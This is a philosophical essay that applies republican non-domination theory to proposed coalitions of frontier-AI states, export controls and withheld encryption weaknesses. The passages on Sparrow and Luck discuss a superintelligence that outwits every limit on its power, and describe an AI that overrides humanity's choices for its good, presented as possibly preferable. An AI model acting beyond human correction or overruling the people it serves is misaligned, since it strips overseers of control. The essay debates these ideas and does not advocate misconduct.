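# Non-domination as a minimum condition for a club of frontier AI states

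## Freedom as non-domination and the proposal for a club of AI states

In political philosophy, republicanism is a tradition of thinking about freedom that runs from ancient Rome through the Italian city-republics to the English, American and French revolutions. Its central claim is that people are free only when nobody has a master's power over them. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived the tradition in the late twentieth century. Pettit calls this freedom non-domination, meaning secure protection against anyone's unchecked power to interfere.

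Modern republicans have mostly applied this idea within a single country, to husbands, employers and governments. AI may produce a much larger case, between countries. Some writers on AI strategy want a club of friendly states to work together to develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of any given time) and to restrict other countries' ability to follow. Supporters expect the club to hold great power over the countries outside it, and they trust it to use that power well. A republican would question that trust first, because in the tradition's best-known example a slave is unfree even though the master is kind.

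### The slave of a kind master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the usual example of a group of slaves with a well-meaning master. The law allows him to treat them more or less as he pleases, including whipping them, but he mostly leaves them alone. Jeremy Bentham and later Isaiah Berlin defended the view that freedom is non-interference, which means that people are free to the extent that nobody obstructs their choices. This is probably still the most common view among English-speaking philosophers. It implies that these slaves have a good deal of freedom, and more than the slaves of a brutal master. Even more oddly, it implies that a slave becomes freer as he gets better at reading his master's moods and pleasing him.

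Republicans accept that the lucky slave and the clever one are better off, but deny that either is freer, because the master can still treat them however he likes. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

Pettit often makes the same point with doors. Berlin compared a free choice to a row of open doors and insisted that all of them must be open, including those the chooser has no wish to use, because otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) agrees and adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at his discretion. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, whoever walks through does so with his permission. Pettit calls this standby control. He finds it in the husband whose culture or law gives him powers that his wife lacks,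 and in the employer who can fire staff at will, however indulgent they are.

A second traditional example is closer to the case of a club of states. An empire rules a colony whose people have no political rights, but it barely governs them. The colonists revolt, win, and set up a government that passes more laws than the empire ever did. Republicans think independence has made the colonists freer, whereas it has made them less free if freedom is non-interference. Some republicans said so during Britain's dispute with its American colonies, including Joseph Priestley, who argued in 1769 that a power able to take one penny from the colonists could equally take their last.

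In the geopolitique.eu interview *What Is Republicanism?* (2024), Pettit recounts a defence of British rule in America, which held that the Americans suffered nothing the British did not, since people in Britain also had to obey Parliament's laws. Republicans replied that the British lived under laws made by their own government, while the Americans lived under those of a foreign master. Pettit also mentions Berlin's concession that a restrained despot, perhaps even a colonial power, might interfere with people less than a democracy would. Someone who cares only about non-interference therefore has no objection in principle to a club of AI states that leaves everyone else alone. Republicans claim to have an objection that does not depend on interference.

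### Interference, domination and unchecked power

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) quotes the standard definition of domination, which Pettit gave in 1997. One agent dominates another to the extent that it has "the capacity to interfere" "on an arbitrary basis" in "certain choices that the other is in a position to make". So domination comes in degrees and can be limited to some choices. For example, an employer might be able to interfere arbitrarily in what a worker says about politics but not in whom the worker marries.

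In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) lists four kinds of interference: removing an option from a choice, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Force removes options, and control of an agenda can too. A penalty replaces an option, because speaking one's mind and losing one's job for it is a different option from speaking one's mind without penalty. Offers usually do not count as interference. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit explains that a reward adds an option if people can turn it down. If they cannot, it reduces their freedom as a penalty would, however welcome it is. All of this holds whether or not the interference is justified, so even a lawful and morally proper hindrance takes away some freedom from the person it hinders.

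The capacity to interfere has to be ready for use, and its holder has to know about it. In Gädeke's example, a villain who has left his gun at home does not dominate the people he meets in a park, and neither does a visitor who doesn't know there is a gun in his bag. In the 2026 paper, Pettit similarly distinguishes an agent who can interfere now from the possibility that such an agent might one day appear. That possibility is a reason to worry in proportion to its likelihood, but it does not yet put anyone under another's power. Much of the power that people fear or hope for from AI is still in the future, and the possibility that a state might gain an overwhelming lead in a few years does not mean that it dominates anyone today.

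Power is "arbitrary" in Pettit's sense when its holder can use it at will, because the people exposed to it cannot control or stop its use. The 2026 paper explains the word as "unchecked". Pettit's 1996 wording, which Hamilton quotes in *Digital Domination* (2025), has "with impunity and at will" in the same place, which is perhaps clearer. "Arbitrary" has caused more trouble than the rest of the definition. In ordinary English it suggests power used randomly or unfairly, and Pettit means neither. If it meant random, a slave who had learned to predict his master would be less dominated than a newcomer, and if it meant unjust, nobody could tell who was free without first settling what justice requires.

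Power can be discretionary and still be checked. The US Federal Reserve has wide discretion, but it does not dominate Americans so long as it must answer to publicly understood goals and use only permitted means. Republican theorists disagree about what kind of check is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some are satisfied when effective, commonly known rules or procedures reliably constrain the powerful, while others require that the affected people themselves control the power, directly or indirectly. A working democracy will often meet both requirements, but a club of states could easily meet only the first, by binding itself with strict published rules that outsiders did not help write and cannot enforce.

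Control by the affected party also makes some interference harmless to freedom. The classic example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his later orders. When the song starts, he demands to be released, and they tighten the ropes. The sailors interfere with him severely, but they do not dominate him, because they are carrying out his instructions.

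Pettit gives a domestic example. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Andrea controls Bob's power over the cupboard, but she would not if he had taken the keys on his own initiative, even out of the same concern for her health.

Republicans apply the same idea to government. Laws and taxes interfere with citizens all the time, but citizens who have an equal share in controlling the state are in a position similar to Ulysses's, except that no single citizen gives the orders. By the same reasoning, a limit on dangerous AI development might dominate nobody if all the affected peoples had helped to set it and could revise it. The republican complaint would apply in full if a club imposed the same limit on peoples who had no say in it.

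### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on democracies to form a global coalition around AI. He thinks another year or two of progress at the current pace will probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He suggests that a government with 100 million of these virtual geniuses could put 10 million each to work on military strategy, making drones, weapons research, and so on. He compares a nation with this technology, facing one three years behind, to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

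Members of the coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely. They would adopt compatible safety standards, work together to track terrorists and others who misuse AI, and share the economic benefits, for example by harmonising the approval of new medicines. They would also defend one another by sharing intelligence and jointly producing enough AI-powered drones and cyberdefences.

Outsiders would go without the chips and the equipment, but Amodei is not quite consistent about who they are. He writes of denying the supply chain to "those outside" the coalition, but elsewhere of denying chips and equipment to "adversaries". Many countries are neither prospective members nor adversaries, and they would be cut off only under the first phrasing. He says that coordination could help bring AI's benefits to developing countries, but this is a hope about what members will do and gives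 those countries nothing they could insist on.

States would join by meeting the coalition's standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression and adopting safeguards at home. The coalition would start with ideologically aligned democracies, then admit less naturally aligned countries willing to comply in return for the benefits. The aim is to make membership steadily more attractive and staying outside "less and less attractive". Ideally the whole world would join, but if it didn't, the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remained repressive. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so there would be no world government and, apparently, no central command.

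Pettit's work suggests that even a body as loose as this club could have the kind of will that can dominate. He allows that groups as well as individuals can dominate, and his example in the 2026 paper is a café full of hostile racists. Though they have no leader or constitution, they dominate a visitor if each of them knows that the others would back him up if he taunted the visitor or ordered him out. States that have promised to defend one another, and have pooled the means to do it, can be at least as sure of each other's support. A single member with a large enough lead could also dominate outsiders without any help.

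Pettit does not discuss export controls, but his definition of interference seems to cover them. When a government forbids its companies to sell chips to an excluded country, a laboratory there loses the option of buying from a willing seller. Governments may be entitled to control their exports, but that affects only whether the interference is justified. The terms of entry look more mixed. An invitation that a country can decline adds to its options, but a policy of penalizing countries that stay outside replaces the option of declining freely with that of declining at a penalty. Amodei's coalition would therefore interfere with outsiders from its first day, if only in a few choices.

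The safeguards in Amodei's essay are domestic. He worries a good deal about what governments might do with AI to their own citizens. He wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, wants their domestic use banned, and doubts that either governments or companies can safely be trusted with the technology without checks on each. Much of this is consistent with republican theory. But the coalition's terms include no comparable check for people outside it, and he accepts a legitimate case for using fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries.

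An earlier proposal went further in reassuring outsiders. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys writers who expect the leader in AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, suggests that once American victory is clear, the United States should offer China and other adversaries a share of the technology's peaceful benefits and a guarantee of "noninterference in their affairs" if they accept limits on its spread. On Berlin's view of freedom, this would give a people nearly everything they could ask for, but a republican would ask what happens if the United States changes its mind. The other states' consent to the deal would not settle the matter. Pettit notes in the 2024 interview that some foreigners agreed to serve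 as slaves in exchange for passage to Rome, and that Roman republicans condemned the bargain even though both sides had consented to it.

### A minimum condition or an ideal

Imagining a club that behaves better than any of those proposed helps isolate what republicans object to. Suppose it gains a lead as large as Amodei describes, but its members mean well and never interfere with anyone outside, not even by withholding chips. The excluded peoples are the populations whose states are outside the club and who have no share in its decisions. Are they still unfree, and if so, does that make the club unacceptable?

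A person could agree with Pettit that people are unfree when they are subject to another's will, even a benevolent one, and still want the club. Philosophers call something a pro tanto wrong when it always counts against an arrangement but can be outweighed. If domination is a wrong of this kind, the club's defenders can admit that the club dominates and point to what it prevents. Amodei's own argument is comparative in this way, since he holds that somebody will have this power and that it is better for democracies to have it than autocracies.

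The comparison has less force if non-domination is a minimum condition. An institution should come as close to an ideal as it can while weighing it against other goods, but it must meet a minimum condition to be acceptable at all. Its other merits don't excuse a failure to meet the condition, and neither does the fact that the alternatives fail too. As an ideal, non-domination would rank a club that consults outsiders above one that ignores them, and both above a hostile autocracy with the same lead, but as a minimum condition it might rule out all three.

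The stricter reading needs a threshold, since domination comes in degrees and no country is entirely beyond the reach of others. Pettit offers one for citizens of a single state. He accepts that dominating any choice may be somewhat bad, but he firmly objects only when domination reaches people's basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in their society, such as speaking, associating, moving about and managing their own affairs. He thinks people are secure enough in those choices when they can look one another in the eye and nobody's power to interfere gives them good reason for fear or deference. This doesn't require perfect protection, since trivial penalties need no guarding against, and social norms or the threat of ostracism are sometimes clearly enough to restrain the powerful.

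On Amodei's description of the gap, it is hard to see how the swordsmen could look the Marines in the eye unless something besides the Marines' good character held the Marines back. But this test of looking others in the eye was designed for fellow citizens who live under one law, and applying it to relations between peoples requires a separate argument. The test may also be too demanding. Nuclear-armed states already have frightening power over most of their neighbours, so a threshold strict enough to condemn the club might also condemn much of the present world order. A republican could accept that result, but would then find it harder to claim that the club introduces a new kind of wrong.

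Very little published work addresses this exact question. Hamilton comes closest in applying republican freedom to AI, but he writes about advertising and social media algorithms and the companies behind them. He finds only two thorough discussions of AI and republican liberty in the related literature. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that automated administration might reduce domination under the right conditions. Jamie Susskind deliberately sets global governance mostly aside in his book *The Digital Republic*.

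There is also work on international domination, though most of it doesn't consider AI. A 2011 conference paper, *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, uses republican ideas to question the division of leading states into benevolent and coercive ones, because the word "benevolent" can hide how much coercion remains. Pettit sets international questions aside in his 2024 chapter, though he mentions having argued elsewhere that peoples should enjoy non-domination in relation to one another and to multinational bodies. Any judgment about a club of AI states has to be inferred from cases such as slavery and empire, which fit imperfectly. Masters had legal power over slaves and empires had governors, while a club that left other states alone would have only its lead in AI.

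## The view that unchecked power dominates even when it is never used

The kind master and the doorkeeper make it plausible that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them, but they don't explain how unused power takes anything away. Pettit offers an explanation in *A Republican Law of Peoples*, a 2010 article on relations between states. He concludes that weaker states could not safely rely on a group of powerful, well-meaning ones, though he doesn't discuss AI.

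### Three ways to control a choice

Suppose A wants B to choose a particular option. In Pettit's sense, A controls the choice to the extent that A makes B more likely to choose as A wishes. Good advice can do this, but Pettit doesn't count it against B's freedom, because B can reject it. He is interested in control that B hasn't agreed to and can't escape, and he describes three ways A can have it.

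The obvious one is interference with B's options, which leads B to choose differently.

A can also watch B, ready to step in if B starts to make a choice A doesn't want. Pettit calls this invigilation. If B happens to want what A wants, A never has to act, and B appears to choose freely. But if B had wanted something else, A would have stepped in and the outcome would have been the same.

Intimidation works through B's expectations. B knows or suspects that A is ready to step in, so B drops the options A would dislike before A has to act. In principle, A need not even be watching, as long as B believes that A is.

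Pettit then argues that A's power replaces B's options with different ones. Without A, B could choose x, y or z. With A standing by, B can choose "x, if A allows it", and the same condition attaches to y and z. Pettit also regards a penalty as replacing one option with another. But a penalty changes what happens to B, while A's permission, if A always gives it, changes only what B's success depends on. Much of the dispute about unused power is over whether this dependence is a loss of freedom.

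### An excluded state with three AI policies

In an invented case, a mid-sized country outside the club is deciding how to get AI for its hospitals, tax offices and army. It can rent models from companies in the club, train its own on imported chips, or buy a system from a rival of the club. If nobody else had any say, there would be a 50 per cent chance that its ministers would rent from the club, a 30 per cent chance that they would train their own model and a 20 per cent chance that they would buy from the rival. In most versions of the case, the club wants them to rent.

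| The club's position | Country rents from the club | Trains its own | Buys from the rival | How often the club acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no power to interfere | 50% | 30% | 20% | Never |
| It bans the chips in advance | 70% | 0% | 30% | Always |
| It watches secretly, ready to block anything but renting | 100% | 0% | 0% | Half the time |
| The ministers know that it is watching and ready | 100% | 0% | 0% | Never |
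| It could block anything but is happy with any choice | 50% | 30% | 20% | Never |

The ban is the crudest method and the least effective for the club, because some of the ministers who wanted a national model go to the rival instead. Secret invigilation gets the club everything it wants, and half the time the club doesn't have to intervene. Intimidation gets the same result without the club ever intervening.

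The friendly club, in the last row, has the same numbers as the first row. If control means raising the probability that others choose as one wishes, a club that is happy with any choice doesn't seem to control this choice. The definition of control is therefore not enough for the argument, and Pettit also needs the claim that a choice made by someone's leave is a different choice.

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, gives a test that separates the first row from the last. On his account, people are free only if they would escape interference even if they had wished to act otherwise, and even if others had not wanted them to act on their wishes. The friendly club passes the first half of this test, since the country could switch from renting to training its own model without interference. It fails the second half because a change in the club's wishes would turn the last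 row into the third or fourth, whereas the same change in a club with no power would leave the first row as it was.

A national model used to depend on the country's own ministers, engineers and budget, but now it also depends on governments that the country's people don't elect. A bank asked to finance the data centre may well want to know whether the club might object. Ministers might sound out the club before announcing anything, or avoid annoying it over unrelated matters such as fishing rights. The club would then be intimidating the country without wanting to, and perhaps without even noticing.

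Pettit's claim doesn't depend on these effects, however. In his view, ministers who never thought about the club would be just as dominated. The example is least persuasive in this case, because the club's power would change only what would have happened if the club had felt otherwise. Critics who measure freedom by the probability of interference would see no loss.

The club's power also comes in degrees. In the 2016 article, Pettit describes the extreme case as one where an agent can interfere without loss, difficulty or opposition. Few states are in that position today. Cutting off a country's rented models would lose the club's companies a customer and frighten others, and sabotaging a data centre would invite retaliation. A lead as large as the one Amodei describes matters to a republican mainly because it could remove these deterrents. A club that started out fairly weak in Pettit's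 sense could come to dominate as its technology improved, without adopting any new policy towards outsiders.

### The benevolent despot

In the 2010 article, Pettit rejects what he calls the "benevolent-despot solution", in which everyone else relies on one overwhelmingly powerful agent that means well. He says it fails in the same way if the despot is "a set of states", which is the closest his argument comes to discussing a club. Adding members may make a group more cautious, since they can restrain each other, but it gives outsiders no control over what the group decides.

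The 2016 article helps to show why the solution is attractive. Pettit imagines citizens who live under a benevolent colonial government, local elite or despot. The ruler might give them excellent laws, so that none of them had to fear a neighbour or an employer. Pettit would say that they were free of private domination, the kind that members of a society inflict on one another. They would still suffer public domination, because their ruler would be treating them well out of goodwill and nothing would force the ruler to continue.

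A club of AI states could put whole countries in this position. Suppose it used its lead to stop any state from attacking or bullying another. A small country with an aggressive neighbour would gain a great deal, and might for the first time be able to deal with that neighbour as an equal, but it would not be the club's equal. Someone might reasonably call this progress, since the country would have one dominator instead of several. Pettit would probably agree that the country was better off but deny that this solved the problem. He looks instead to international institutions and to weaker states banding together.

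A public promise from the club would help a little. Pettit argues in 2016 that states are agents that can speak for themselves, and that by making a pledge they invite others to rely on it and expose themselves to complaint and sanction if they break it. A club that has promised to leave outsiders alone therefore has more to lose by interfering with them than one that has made no promise. But someone has to be strong enough to impose the sanctions, and the larger the club's lead, the fewer such parties there would be.

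Pettit also claims that power is most perfect when it need not be used. A ruler who must keep sending in troops has subjects who think resistance is worth trying, while the subjects of a ruler who never sends them may no longer consider it. If this is right, a club's long record of leaving other states alone is weaker evidence of non-domination than it seems, because a club with perfect power and a club with no power would have the same record.

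The same reasoning makes domination hard to detect. Any peaceful relationship between a strong state and a weak one could be peaceful because the strong state's power is so complete that it never needs to interfere. But if republicans treated every absence of interference as a sign of such power, no evidence could count against their theory. The stronger state's response when the weaker one does something it plainly dislikes is better evidence, though still not conclusive. The stronger state may tolerate defiance because it can't stop it or because it chooses not to for now, and only the first would mean that the weaker state is free.

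### Withheld weaknesses in encryption

A case from December 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone has an unused power. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

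The case involves two companies and a government rather than a club of states, but that government would presumably lead a coalition of the kind Amodei wants, and Amodei runs one of the companies. The case also resembles such a coalition because a few well-meaning parties hold knowledge that could give them power over nearly everyone else, and they say they don't mean to misuse it.

Reading someone's messages seems to count as interference in Pettit's sense, though this isn't obvious. Suppose an excluded country's foreign ministry sends its ambassador a confidential instruction and a foreign agency decrypts it. The ministry could still send the instruction, but it was writing to the agency as well as the ambassador without knowing it. Its option of writing in private seems to have been both replaced and misrepresented. Some cryptographic weaknesses would allow blunter interference. Computers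 also rely on cryptography to check that a payment order or a software update is genuine, so someone who could forge an update might be able to shut down a power station. Decryption would also make invigilation much easier, since an agent has to know what others are planning in order to step in at the right moment.

So a working attack would be a power to interfere, but it is less clear whether anyone has one. "No immediate threat" might mean that nobody can yet carry out an attack, or that those who can don't intend to. Only the first would be evidence against domination, because a master who doesn't intend to interfere still dominates. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, supports the first reading, reporting that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

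The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, has been less reassuring. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that an NSA notice of 2 December called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said jointly that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, and people outside the companies and the government have no way to do so.

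Gädeke's villain who has left his gun at home does not dominate the people in the park. On VandeHei's account, the companies are closer to someone who has worked out how to make a gun and owns a large workshop. On the public evidence, the findings probably do not yet give them the power to interfere. But the remaining step takes computing power, which the leading AI companies have in unusual quantities, and outsiders might not notice if someone took that step. Intimidation could also start before the power exists, because a foreign ministry that suspects its messages are being read will start to write them differently, whether or not anyone is reading them.

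Unlike a slave, the excluded country can escape without anyone's permission, by changing its encryption. The post-quantum standards are public, and the United States has warned the whole world to hurry. By giving that warning, the companies and the government gave up some, but not all, of the advantage they could have had by keeping quiet. The joint statement doesn't name the affected methods, so others can't tell which of their systems to fix first. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many poorer governments will surely take longer. Messages recorded before the change could also become readable later.

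The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, wrote about the discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing findings that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open inquiry in which independent researchers tried to break each other's systems. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country's borders or "a handful of AI laboratories".

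Goldwasser says cryptography lets people, businesses and governments deal with each other without "unconditional trust", which is close to what a republican wants from any protection against the powerful. Her argument is about security and doesn't mention domination, and the article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Open research helps because it gives weaker parties the means to protect themselves. Anthropic had published a different set of AI-assisted findings on 30 November, about the lattice mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser judges that the new attack in them would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use. Because these findings were published, cryptographers in every country could check her judgment, which they cannot do with the withheld findings.

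Her doubt about containment is more awkward for a republican. If others will soon make the same discoveries, there is less reason to worry about a lasting monopoly. But a second holder would not free the excluded country, which would then be exposed to two powers instead of one, and the second might be less friendly. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. Better encryption would free the country, however many others have the attack.

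The American response may make that harder. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering a rule that people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry must hold US security clearances. It may also limit how far commercial users can use AI to search for weaknesses in encryption, and review any significant findings first. There are good reasons for each measure, since the same tools help attackers. But an excluded country's cryptographers could no longer test their own systems with the best models, and an American agency would learn of new weaknesses before they did. That would be interference in a fairly ordinary sense, and it would also make the remaining unused power more one-sided.

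### A friendly superintelligence

Other philosophers have applied the argument about benevolent power to AI itself. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if computers ever got control, they might keep us as pets "if we're lucky". Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain, have since tried to work out how to make it care about human welfare. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even if they succeeded, the outcome would not be acceptable, because humans would still be in the position of pets with a kind owner.

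Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's 1997 definition of domination to consider whether a friendly AI could avoid dominating people. He argues that an AI that interfered only in people's interests would still dominate them, as a benevolent dictator would. He sees some merit in the suggestion that the AI could ask people what they want and then do it, but he holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". This requires the powerful to listen to people and justify themselves in terms those people accept. It also requires that the powerful can be stopped if the justification fails, as citizens can ultimately stop a government by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power, so a friendly one could meet the first requirement but never the second.

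He then considers an AI whose makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but answers that such a machine could still harm us if it wanted to. Freedom would require that it *could not* act against human interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build in such a limit. He also thinks it would be dangerous, since the machine's fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own. He concludes that if research might really lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it at all.

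Much of this argument also applies to a group of states. People would have the same reason to pander to a friendly club as to a friendly machine, and they would likewise fail Pettit's test of looking others in the eye. The point about overthrow applies less well, because a club consists of governments that their own citizens can remove, so its power is not beyond human control in the way that Sparrow fears. But a voter in an excluded country can't vote out a club member's leaders, and voters inside the club may like a policy precisely because it puts them first.

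Excluded peoples have had weaker checks against great powers, such as rival powers, the burden of occupying a hostile country and the threat of retaliation. These have sometimes been enough to defeat a much stronger state. A decisive strategic advantage would by definition overcome them, and a club that had one would look much like Sparrow's superintelligence to those outside it. The comparison is much looser without such an advantage. Existing great powers are not comparable to superintelligences, even for their smallest neighbours, and Sparrow's argument doesn't show otherwise.

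Unlike Sparrow's machine, states also have no fixed motives. Elections, coups and wars change what governments want, and democracies are designed to let voters change it. Nobody has proposed a way to make a government unable to want something. Sparrow finds such a guarantee barely imaginable for a machine, and it is even less available for a club, so the case for relying on the club's goodwill is weaker. However, a club that turned unfriendly would have critics inside its own parliaments and armies, whereas a machine that did so might be beyond anyone's control.

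Sparrow's remedy is the hardest part of the argument to apply to a club of states. A halt to research can bind every country only if someone is able to stop those that carry on, and a club strong enough to do that could dominate other countries even if it built no superintelligence itself.

### Luck's reply

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Morgan Luck accepts most of Sparrow's analysis and applies it to a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and who may never intervene in the world. Such a God could interfere in people's choices without their control, and they could not overthrow him or look him in the eye as equals. By Sparrow's reasoning, he would dominate them, and they should want him not to exist. Luck expects many readers to find that hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would like there to be one.

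He traces the trouble to the premise that we should want to be free. In one of his two imagined futures, humanity has a friendly AI that can't act against human interests. People grow decadent and fearful, and set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might rival them. The other future is the same except that the AI can stop them, and does. Luck thinks the second is plainly better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", or as free as we can be while leaving room for someone to dominate us for the right reasons. He compares this to parenting, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing that power would deprive the children of good care and intimacy, but that parents should choose the least dominating arrangement they can.

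Luck agrees with Pettit that dominated people lose freedom, and denies only that this loss always makes things worse overall. In effect, he treats domination as a pro tanto wrong, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. His reply is therefore a much bigger problem for people who treat non-domination as a minimum condition than for those who treat it as one value among several.

He writes that if the only way to stop a terrorist organisation or a "rogue nation" from committing an atrocity is to interfere in its choices in ways it can't control, then arguably someone should dominate it. Supporters of a club could use this argument to justify dominating a state that was preparing a biological weapon. The argument is weaker for the other countries outside the club, which the same lead would put in the club's power even though they are not planning atrocities.

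Pettit could accept part of the example without giving up much. In the 2016 article he says that being a free person can't include the freedom to interfere arbitrarily with others, because everyone must be able to enjoy the same freedom at once. If the same holds for peoples, a country has no claim to be free to commit atrocities, and stopping it need not violate any freedom it was entitled to. Pettit would object to letting the club alone decide when to stop it. This difficulty doesn't show in Luck's stories because he tells the reader which side is right. In international politics the states involved usually disagree about that, and the one with the power to intervene often has a stake in the outcome.

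Luck's argument also depends on the dominator being good. His God is good by definition, and his ideal AI would interfere only when interfering was right, after weighing the loss of freedom. Luck isn't particularly confident that even a friendly superintelligence would meet that standard. Governments certainly don't, and a group of them would probably do no better than its most influential member. The parallel with parents is weaker still. Luck says that benevolent domination may be permissible for children when it is not for adults, and colonial powers used to justify their rule by describing whole peoples as children.

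Gheaus's standard may help the club's critics more than its defenders. Even if preventing an atrocity justifies some domination, the club would have to choose the least dominating way to prevent it. A power to inspect and shut down laboratories that make biological weapons would affect a few choices that hardly any country has a legitimate interest in making. A general lead in AI would give the club power over what other countries trade, build and say to one another, and preventing atrocities would justify that only if no narrower power would work.

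## The view that dependence and unfair rules dominate too

A club of AI states could gain power over other countries without planning to. Its companies might sell the best systems, other countries might come to rely on them, and the club's members might end up writing the rules for everyone because they understood the technology best. Pettit would ask who now has the power to interfere with whom. Other republicans think people can lose their freedom in this way even when it is unclear who has that power.

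### Agents and systems

Republican thinkers traditionally wrote about freedom inside a single city or state and said little about world poverty. In *Republicanism and Global Justice* (2013, first published in 2010), the political philosopher Cécile Laborde tries to fill this gap. She distinguishes two forms of domination. Agent-relative domination is the kind Pettit describes, in which one party has unchecked power to interfere with another. Systemic domination comes from basic structures, such as laws and economic arrangements, that make some parties strong and others weak.

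Lovett (2016), in *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?*, describes a marriage that shows how agent-relative and systemic domination fit together, though he doesn't use Laborde's terms. In a patriarchal society, the law lets husbands treat their wives much as they like, and women have few opportunities outside marriage. Each husband's power over his own wife is agent-relative, while the law and the lack of other opportunities are systemic. Because of these systemic conditions, leaving her husband wouldn't help a wife much, as she would probably need another.

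Laborde is particularly concerned with what she calls capability-denying domination, which is roughly domination that leaves people without the most basic capabilities. Philosophers use "capability" for something a person is really able to do or be, such as to read or to stay healthy. Lacking basic capabilities can also expose people to domination. People who can't feed themselves are in no position to refuse an employer's terms, and a government that can't feed its people has much the same problem with a lender.

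### Why inequality matters as well as poverty

Most republicans agree that rich countries owe something to very poor ones. Pettit's reason, according to Lovett, is that a state with too few resources can't perform its basic functions and so can't represent its people. In *A republican law of peoples*, Pettit wants better-off states to help such peoples acquire a state that represents them and a place in an international order that doesn't dominate them. Lovett compares this to John Rawls's duty of assistance, which ends once a struggling society can run its own affairs. After that, one country may stay much richer than another without wronging it.

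Laborde goes further. In *On the Uses of Republican Liberty in Global Political Theory*, the political scientist Henrik Enroth (2012) reports that she sees strong reasons both to lift people out of absolute poverty and to reduce large inequalities, because reducing inequalities would curb the power of dominant states. Aid can give a poor country hospitals and schools while leaving its donors just as able to set the terms on which it trades and borrows. But Laborde wants to curb only the inequalities that underpin capability-denying domination, so she needn't object to Norway being richer than Portugal.

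AI makes the difference between poverty and inequality unusually sharp. Suppose a club and an outsider start level, and on some measure the outsider's best AI becomes twice as capable every year while the club's becomes three times as capable. After five years the outsider's AI is 32 times as capable as it was and the club's is 243 times as capable, which puts the club more than seven times ahead. The outsider is now far better at reading X-rays, because a tumour doesn't become harder to spot when somebody else has a better model. But it may be worse at protecting its power grid, because that depends on how its systems compare with an attacker's.

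A club that gave its medical AI away would therefore do a lot to reduce poverty but might do nothing to limit its own power. Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore point out in *Domination and Global Political Justice* (2015) that a benevolent dominator could distribute goods justly among the world's people and still dominate them, just as a kind master can keep a slave well supplied. Even if Amodei's coalition did help bring AI's benefits to developing countries, as he hopes, that would not answer Laborde.

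Lovett sets out an argument, common among republicans, against worrying about gaps between countries. If citizens within each country are roughly equal, they can hold their own government to account, however much richer another country is. He adds that only the most severe poverty prevents this, since even some very poor communities have established democracy and the rule of law. This seems right, but voters gain little from holding their government to account if it has very little power.

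### What a free state needs

Laborde and the political theorist Miriam Ronzoni take up that problem in *What Is a Free State?* (2016). They keep much of an old republican idea, that people are free when they are citizens of a country that is itself free. Lovett reports that they think only states can combine the rule of law, democratic control and equal relations between citizens in one structure. But under globalisation, a state free of foreign rule can still be unable to decide much for itself.

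Tax competition, which Ronzoni has written about separately, shows how this can happen. If companies can move their money freely, each government has a reason to tax it a little less than its neighbours do. All of them may end up with less revenue than their voters want, although none has given another an order.

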